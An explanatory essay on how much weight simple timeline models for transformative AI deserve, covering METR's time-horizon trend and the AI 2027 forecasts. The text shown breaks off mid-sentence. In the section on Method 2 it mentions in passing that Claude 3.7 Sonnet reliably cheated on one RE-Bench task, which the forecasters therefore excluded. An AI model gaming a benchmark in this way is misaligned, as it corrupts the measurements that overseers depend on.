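# How much weight to give simple models that forecast transformative AI

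## What a timeline model is, and what a toy model can show

A timeline model is a quantitative model that estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone, giving either a date or a probability distribution over dates. The milestone may be narrow, such as an AI that can take over all the coding at the company that built it, or it may be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most timeline models are short. Typically the modeller extends a measured trend into the future and finds when it reaches a level that seems to correspond to the milestone.

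The best-known recent timeline models accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of near-future superintelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. That June, the computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which accepted "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise but objected to people "basing life decisions on them". The forecasters replied that many decisions depend on when advanced AI arrives, whether or not anyone models it, and that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, which they considered worse than intuition combined with a model.

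A toy model deliberately leaves out most of what could matter in order to show how a few factors interact. Everyone in this dispute agrees that such models have some value but don't deserve complete trust. They disagree about whether a model's output is evidence for when transformative AI will arrive.

### The parts of a timeline model

Suppose some measured quantity stands at 1 today and doubles every six months. Growth with a constant doubling time like this is exponential. Suppose the modeller also believes that the milestone arrives when the quantity reaches 1,000. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the wait is about ten times six months, or five years. In general:

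wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting value)

That is already a timeline model, with a measured quantity, a growth rule and a threshold. The six months and the 1,000 are its parameters, and both are open to argument. Varying them gives these waits, in years:

| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
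| 10,000 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. Because growth is exponential, even a large error in the threshold adds or removes only a few doublings. In the middle column, being wrong about the threshold by a factor of ten changes the wait by 20 months, whatever the threshold.

The last part is a set of probability distributions. The modeller gives the doubling time a range instead of a single value, say an 80% chance that it lies between four and nine months, and does the same for the threshold, say between 100 and 10,000. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, works out the wait, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The middle result is the median forecast, and the central 80% of results span the 80% interval. With lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), these made-up ranges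 give a median of about five years and an 80% interval of roughly three to eight.

The simpler of the two models behind AI 2027 has the same structure. It extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started the time horizon at 15 minutes, a figure from METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI models. They estimated that it doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, after weighing a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 against a faster one of about three and a half months since 2024. Their milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

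Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The factor of 80 between these thresholds is only a little over six doublings, which would take about 28 months at the doubling time they used, and less if growth accelerates. The median forecast was 2027 for both, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

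Of these inputs, only the 15 minutes comes directly from a measurement. The doubling time is a judgement about which stretch of data to trust, and the threshold is a judgement about a machine that did not yet exist. In December 2025 the forecasters acknowledged, in a disclaimer added to the page, that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### Uncertainty about numbers and uncertainty about form

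The interval of three to eight years leaves out much of what the modeller doesn't know, because every simulated run in the invented example used the same rule, steady doubling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the quantity reaches 1,000 in about three and a quarter years instead of five. If each takes 10% longer, it needs nearly eight. If growth levels off at 600, the quantity never reaches 1,000, and no amount of sampling will produce that outcome because none of the runs has a ceiling.

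Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the doubling time or the threshold. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether steady doubling is the right rule, or whether the measured quantity has much to do with the milestone. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) gives the mathematical reason why structural uncertainty is harder to handle. Statisticians know how to spread probability over numbers, such as the possible values of a parameter, but the form of a model is a function, and it is not at all clear how to spread probability over the space of possible functions.

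Modellers can spread probability across several growth rules. Lifland gave 45% to the time horizon doubling at a steady rate, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same rules 50%, 40% and 10%. This is better than relying on one rule, but the weights are opinions, and they cover only three of an unlimited number of possible rules. titotal drew six curves for the same time-horizon measurements, each with some rationale for which data points to trust, and got arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from within a year to never.

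A model's omissions can matter more than anything it includes. Thompson and Smith cite the economic models that many central banks used before the financial crisis of 2007–8. These models had no financial sector, so they may well have been unable to produce a banking collapse, however widely an economist varied the parameters. Thompson and Smith call such an event a "Big Surprise" and argue that it invalidates a model's probabilities outright, whereas ordinary bad luck would only require updating them.

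They also argue for a more dramatic "Hawkmoth Effect", in which a slight error in the equations of a chaotic system eventually makes even the best probability forecast wildly wrong. The argument doesn't carry over directly to a doubling trend, which isn't chaotic. A small error in the trend's growth rule has a small effect at first, but the error compounds and can become large over ten doublings.

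AI forecasts can depend heavily on the form of the model. When the AI Futures Project released the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to its earlier model, its median date for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. Most of the shift came from changes in how the model represents AI speeding up AI research. The group says those changes affected its views more than the new data that had come in since April.

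Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which the model is correct. If a quantity crosses 1,000 within eight years in 90% of runs, that is a fact about model-land. Anyone who concludes from it, without adjustment, that the real-world milestone has a 90% chance of arriving within eight years has made an expert judgement, usually without noticing, that the model's structure is perfect.

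### Four uses of a model

A modeller can offer a timeline model as an illustration, a guide to which assumption matters most, a bound on the arrival date of transformative AI, or a prediction of that date. The same few lines of code can serve all four purposes, but the modeller has to show something different for each.

Illustration is the least demanding use of a model. Philosophers of science discuss models used this way as "toy models". *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) applies the term, without disparagement, to models that are extremely simple, strongly idealised and about a real phenomenon. Its main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agent are scattered at random on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. After a few rounds the agents have sorted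 themselves into separate blocks, although every agent would have been content in a mixed area. The model shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist preferences, even though nobody thinks a real city such as Chicago works this way.

Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-possibly" understanding, as opposed to "how-actually" understanding, and say the difference depends on whether a well-confirmed theory supports the model. They call a model with such a theory "embedded" and one without it "autonomous". A model of the Earth circling the Sun with no other planets is false, but it is embedded, so an astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and estimate how much difference they make. Schelling's model is autonomous, so nobody can work out how much its omissions distort its results. Timeline models look firmly autonomous too, because there is no confirmed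 theory of AI progress from which to calculate the effect of what a doubling trend leaves out.

A timeline model that succeeds as an illustration shows that a set of assumptions is consistent and can lead to a particular outcome, such as superhuman coders within a few years with no sudden break in the trend. This counters the view that an early date is impossible, but it gives someone who merely thinks an early date is unlikely very little reason to change their mind.

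Even the modest claim that something is possible needs support from outside the model. Sjölin Wirling's *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges the common view that a toy model shows something to be possible if its imagined world is credible in the way a good novel is. Credible fiction can describe impossible things. Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* is coherent, yet its plot depends on people who perceive the future. Sjölin Wirling argues that to avoid mistaking coherence for possibility, readers need either a better account of credibility or the right background knowledge, which philosophers have yet to specify. Similarly, consistent arithmetic in a timeline model does not show that the chips and training data for ten more doublings can exist.

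Nguyen (2020), in *It's not a game*, is more generous, arguing that a toy model can represent its target accurately, as a complex model can, if people interpret it properly. The toy model trades precision for generality. On this view, the invented example correctly shows that when a quantity doubles steadily, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date of reaching it by a little over three doubling times, but the example is not precise enough to predict the year.

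Sensitivity analysis means changing one assumption at a time to find out which affects the result most. The AI Futures Project says it builds quantitative models partly because they have helped it see which arguments deserve attention. For the analysis to be reliable, the ranking of assumptions has to hold when the model's form changes, and it may not. Under steady six-month doublings, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 20 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same change adds about six months, and the argument over the threshold hardly matters. A factor left out of the model will appear to have no effect.

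A bound is a claim such as "probably not before this date" or "surprising if not by that one". Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when the computation needed to train a brain-sized AI would become affordable. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended the report as a way to set bounds. He agreed with most of the criticisms, including that it treated computing power as the only serious obstacle and that AI would almost certainly not arrive in the way it described. He still thought it supported estimates such as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036.

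For a bound to hold, the factors left out of the model must all push the same way or be too small to matter. Karnofsky lists factors that push both ways, since scarce training data would delay transformative AI and better algorithms would bring it sooner. His bounds therefore depend as much on informal reasoning about the omissions as on the model. A bound can still hold even if the central forecast is wrong. The report's headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible", according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but an earlier arrival would not contradict "surprising if not by 2060".

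Predictions need the most justification, and Thompson and Smith describe two ways to provide it. For "weather-like" tasks, where forecasts come due repeatedly, the modeller can keep testing the model on data that did not exist when it was built. For "climate-like" tasks, the event lies further off than the useful life of the model, so the forecaster cannot build up such a record and has to add an explicit judgement of how far to trust the model. Their example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which took the 90% range from its climate models for temperatures in 2100 and judged that the real outcome had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. That judgement, made by people who knew the models well, moved more than twenty percentage points of probability outside the range.

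Lifland has done something similar. With his parameters, the successor model gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it does not represent. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of full automation from 2062 to 2085. Thompson and Smith recommend this practice, though the size of the correction is a guess.

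Thompson and Smith partly support both sides of the original dispute. They write that the choice "is not between model-land or nothing", which is close to the forecasters' position. But they also call it "a nonsense" to use a misinformative forecast just because it is the best available, so a model has to be adequate for the purpose at hand, even if every alternative is worse.

Timeline models only partly meet this standard. New AI models come out every few months, and METR can measure their time horizons, so the growth rule can be tested regularly, somewhat as weather forecasts are. The threshold can't be tested until the milestone arrives. A run of correct forecasts about time horizons would be good evidence for the growth rule, but it wouldn't show whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of six weeks or ten years.

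## METR's trend line: extrapolating from one measured series

The simplest widely used timeline model is a straight line through METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. It needs only a starting level and a doubling time, and METR estimates both from test results. METR first published the line in March 2025. Companies have released many AI models since then, so anyone can check how well the line predicted their time horizons.

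### From test results to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a skilled human 30 seconds or less. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulation run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems, set at eight hours each. The very short tasks were included so that models from before 2023 could be measured on the same scale as recent ones.

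To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR had no human timings and estimated the length itself. On tasks longer than 30 seconds, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

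Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, with software that gave it tools, and a program scored the results. For every model, the researchers fitted a curve relating success to task length:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes humans, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. A model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold, the formula gives a model a 36% chance of success on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and a 12% chance on tasks ten times as long as that horizon.

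AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. Nor does it mean that the AI can do anything a person could do in that time. People often make both mistakes, and METR rejects both readings on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, instead of being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

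The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means steady doubling, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### The 2025 forecast

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which the researchers added when they revised the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. On the trend line between them, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy batch of tasks would raise every model's score together and leave the slope much the same. They also ran a backcast, using a model to reproduce what has already happened. Without the very short tasks, the trend from 2023 to 2025 agreed with the trend since 2019, although it was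 about 20% faster.

The paper already contained signs that growth had sped up. The o3 model lay well above the line, and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. The researchers had little confidence in the recent trend, since only seven frontier models had come out in 2024 and early 2025.

METR then turned the trend into a timeline model by choosing a threshold of one month, or 167 working hours. It chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after roughly that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as they do. The long-run trend reaches the threshold in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. The faster recent trend reaches it in 2027, or possibly late 2026.

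The researchers warned that the interval covered only noise in the data and choices of method. It left out the possibilities that the trend would change and that progress on these tasks would not carry over to real work, which they said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

### A longer set of tasks

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, came out as follows:

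| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run doubling time hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, though the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains. The choice of years affects the trend more. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019.

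The expansion helped METR only briefly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described even the new suite as "nearly saturated". In the spring, foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* put the longest measured horizon at 12 hours and said "we've just lost our yardstick". In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

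METR's methods then changed. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project. Later that month, METR (2026) used five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5.

METR published its next update of the chart on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that those capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite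 are estimates.

### How the line did

These results allow an out-of-sample test, which compares a model with data that did not exist when its makers built it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR puts its 50% horizon at 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106. Twenty months later, in October 2026, a line starting from one hour would have reached these levels:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Predicted horizon |
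|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, models since 2019 | 7 hours |
| 143 days | Kwa and colleagues, 2024 models only | 19 hours |
| 4.5 months | Lifland and Jurkovic, for AI 2027 | 22 hours |
| 4 months | Round figure for the faster trend | 32 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the seven-month line was too low by a factor of more than five. Even starting from the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, it would have reached only about 13 hours. The four-month line came much closer. Going from one hour to 40 in 20 months implies a doubling time of about 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months Faisal reports.

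The November figure is rough, and it comes from different tasks than the February 2025 one. But the seven-month line had already failed on the old suite. It would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, about a year after a model did. It's unclear from the data which of the faster lines was best, because a factor-of-two error in the latest horizon would be enough to reorder them.

METR's chart deserves only partial credit for predicting all this. Its headline result in 2025 was a seven-month doubling time, and the faster trend was a caveat. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, METR had suggested a recent doubling time of three to five months, based on very few models. Over 20 months, that range would take the time horizon to anywhere from 16 to about 100 hours. Some later coverage leaves out the seven-month result. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated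 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describe a doubling time of about four months as the original chart's finding.

Choosing the recent trend over the long one was a judgement call, and not an obvious one in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He described progress as probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, "but not much faster". He had thought an eight-hour horizon by that summer was a real possibility, but it had not happened.

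A later starting point gives a similar result. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the January 2026 suite. Eleven months of growth would take that to about 17 hours at the doubling time measured since 2019, 31 hours at the one since 2023, and 72 hours at the one since 2024. The reported horizon of a working week lies between the last two figures. The trend since 2024, which was fitted to two years of models, overshot, so the most recent data was not automatically the best guide.

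Forecasts that adjusted the recent trend by judgement were also too low. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, but within about a month she thought that was too low. *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but gave a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess. This was sensible because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and could not keep multiplying their spending on it for long. As of November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared.

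The models that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet share methods, and often developers, so their points on the line amount to one test rather than several independent successes. They are good evidence that growth stayed fast for 20 months, but much weaker evidence for any claim about the next five years.

### Uncertain human times and few long tasks

METR's measurements have always been weakest for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under three hours to over 12, an improvement on the original suite, where the upper end was 21 hours. METR called the new intervals "still very wide" and said it was working on more long tasks.

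In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, which treats the human time for each task as known, to allow for small samples, failed human attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

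This supports METR's view that the slope is more trustworthy than the level, with one exception that ErnestScribbler could not test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which could change the doubling time.

It is also doubtful that human time measures difficulty evenly for an AI. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that some simple spatial puzzles are hard for AIs, while some jobs that would take a person extremely long are quick for them. He still thinks the clear trend line suggests that METR is measuring something real. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, instead of assuming, as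 METR does, that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was almost flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Much of the climb from GPT-4o's horizon of about six minutes, in May 2024, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour took place on the flat stretch, so in early 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have said that the apparent acceleration was partly a quirk of the scale. The later climb from one hour to a working week was about as fast, and it was entirely above the flat stretch.

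### Benchmark tasks and real work

A program can check the answer to every task in METR's original suite. Ord notes that reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these, because the developer can reward correct answers automatically. The suite may therefore sample the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

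Kwa and colleagues tried to address this in their original paper. They rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Both points are correct, but they affect different parts of a forecast. The low success rate on messy tasks affects the forecast's starting level, while the doubling time depends on how fast that rate is rising. However, the messier tasks were still benchmark tasks, and a program scored them too.

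The paper also includes a small test on real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took five to 18 times longer to fix them than the people who maintained the code, and the AIs' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that counts as an hour on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced insider three to 12 minutes. METR accepts this, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

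Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. According to a software engineer's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the most important question about a month-long task is whether the AI has a reliable way to test its answer. The reviewer expects AIs to succeed half the time within five years when they have such a test, but real software work often lacks one. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

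*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with real work, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's sources inferred the extrapolated horizons from the models' scores on a composite of other benchmarks; METR did not measure them. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own staff take, some of the gap may just be the difference in speed between insiders and contractors.

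The effect of this gap on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the delay is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark, and no fixed delay will correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but measuring this growth for longer would do the most to show how much we can learn about real work from METR's line.

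Other evidence points to a substantial gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update included tasks that have no automatic check. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both reports can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using, which is roughly how Faisal interprets them. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and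 did worse than humans.

Moving from clearly below to borderline above in one year is real improvement, but a doubling time can't be calculated from verbal ratings, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends in it to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

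These results matter because people use the time horizon to forecast milestones that METR does not measure. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists citing METR's chart as evidence that human-level AI is close, and people worried about safety citing it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI" in an article that METR recommended as "particularly nuanced". Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph".

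Most timeline models that use METR's data forecast when AI will automate AI research. That requires an AI to choose which questions to pursue and recognise useful results, as well as write code that passes tests. A model can be much better at some of these than others. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Evidence about whether AI can automate research has to come from sources other than the trend line, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

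The one-month threshold is about two doublings beyond a working week. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the trend line would cross that threshold around the middle of 2027, two years before the original paper's central estimate. METR could confirm that prediction with enough long tasks and reliable human timings. This would show that an AI can complete about half of a set of month-long software tasks with checkable answers, but not whether the same AI could do a researcher's job for a month.

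## The AI 2027 timelines model: how it was built, criticised and corrected

METR's line gives only time horizons. To turn it into a date for a superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic had to make assumptions about cost, about AI speeding up research, and about the parts of an engineer's job that METR's tasks leave out. They did this in two ways, labelled Method 1 and Method 2, and published the code, which was about 300 lines long.

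Lifland and Jurkovic defined a superhuman coder as an AI system with which a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

### Method 1: extending the time horizon

Method 1 starts by counting the doublings between a 15-minute time horizon and the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic sets that threshold at a month and a half of working time, which is ten doublings away, and Lifland sets it at ten years, which is about 16 doublings away. Method 1 then adds a lag, because the first AI to reach the threshold may be too slow or too expensive to count as a superhuman coder. The forecasters estimate this lag at four months, with an 80% interval of two weeks to 30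 months.

These waits assume that AI progress continues at its 2024 pace. The model then shortens them, on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. It multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that starts at about 1.1, meaning that research goes 10% faster with AI than without it. The factor rises to 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Half of AI progress in the model comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which the factor doesn't affect, so Lifland's 8.5 makes overall progress 4.75 times faster. Finally, the model subtracts about a month because companies have better AIs in-house than the ones they have released.

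With every input at its middle value, the arithmetic goes roughly like this, in months from April 2025:

| Step | Jurkovic, steady doubling | Jurkovic, each doubling 10% shorter | Lifland, steady doubling | Lifland, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the threshold | 45 | 29 | 73 | 37 |
| Add the cost and speed lag | 49 | 33 | 77 | 41 |
| Apply the research speed-up | 29 | 20 | 40 | 21 |
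| Subtract the in-house lead | 28 | 19 | 39 | 20 |
| Arrival | Aug 2027 | Nov 2026 | July 2028 | Dec 2026 |

The real simulation drew most inputs from ranges and mixed the growth rules. Lifland's median was August 2027, between his two dates in the table. The research speed-up matters far more than the other two adjustments, shortening Jurkovic's wait by about 40% and Lifland's by nearly half.

### Method 2: a benchmark and a list of gaps

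Lifland put significantly more weight on Method 2. He preferred to estimate the gaps between benchmark tasks and real engineering one by one, instead of raising the time-horizon threshold to cover them all.

The model starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks, dropping one that an AI could pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The median human scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average in eight hours. A curve fitted to past AI scores reached that level in 2026.

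An AI that saturates RE-Bench might still be a poor engineer, so the forecasters listed what it would lack and guessed how long each gap would take to close. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-authored this part. Its team studied the models with Kokotajlo and Lifland in Berkeley and then made its own versions, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). These are the middle estimates, in months at the 2024 pace of progress:

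| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

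The middle estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, before the model applies the same research speed-up as in Method 1.

Lifland's estimate of six months for working without tests shows how rough these numbers are. He guessed that taking away an AI's ability to try many answers and keep the best-scoring one would set it back 1 to 18 months. He then guessed how much of the gap this represented, and how much of the gap earlier progress would already have closed. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the guesses, got a range of 0.8 to 45 months, and kept it because it seemed about right. FutureSearch's forecasters had a reason to go higher, because AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did, so having no score to check would set the agents back more.

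Method 2 gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasters then adjusted for influences outside both methods, such as geopolitics and the economy, which gave overall medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the company's disagreement in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, while praising the other forecasts as excellently done. Although all three forecasts used the same structure, their Method 2 medians were up to five years apart. The structure made it easy to see where the forecasters disagreed but did little to settle who was right.

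### A story set in 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. None of the overall medians was that early. The date came mostly from Kokotajlo's views at the start of the project. In the AXRP interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said work on the story began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was around 2027. METR's time-horizon paper did not exist yet. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the timelines forecast came late and was mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

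The model did influence what the forecasters believed. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after he worked on it, and Kokotajlo moved his date later, to 2028, in large part because of it. But the model could not have been the source of a date the team had chosen a year earlier.

The team defended 2027 as one of the most likely years. When a distribution has a long tail, its median can be later than its most likely year. In the first version of Method 1, Lifland's most likely year was 2026, his median was August 2027, and he put a 10% chance on a date after 2039. But readers saw the story first, and the distributions were in an appendix. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for style, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as what "we think" will happen, with coding agents that "will finally be good enough" in 2027. In November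 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### The research speed-up, run backwards

titotal's most productive test was a backcast of the research speed-up. The code calculated the factor like this:

factor = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)ˢ

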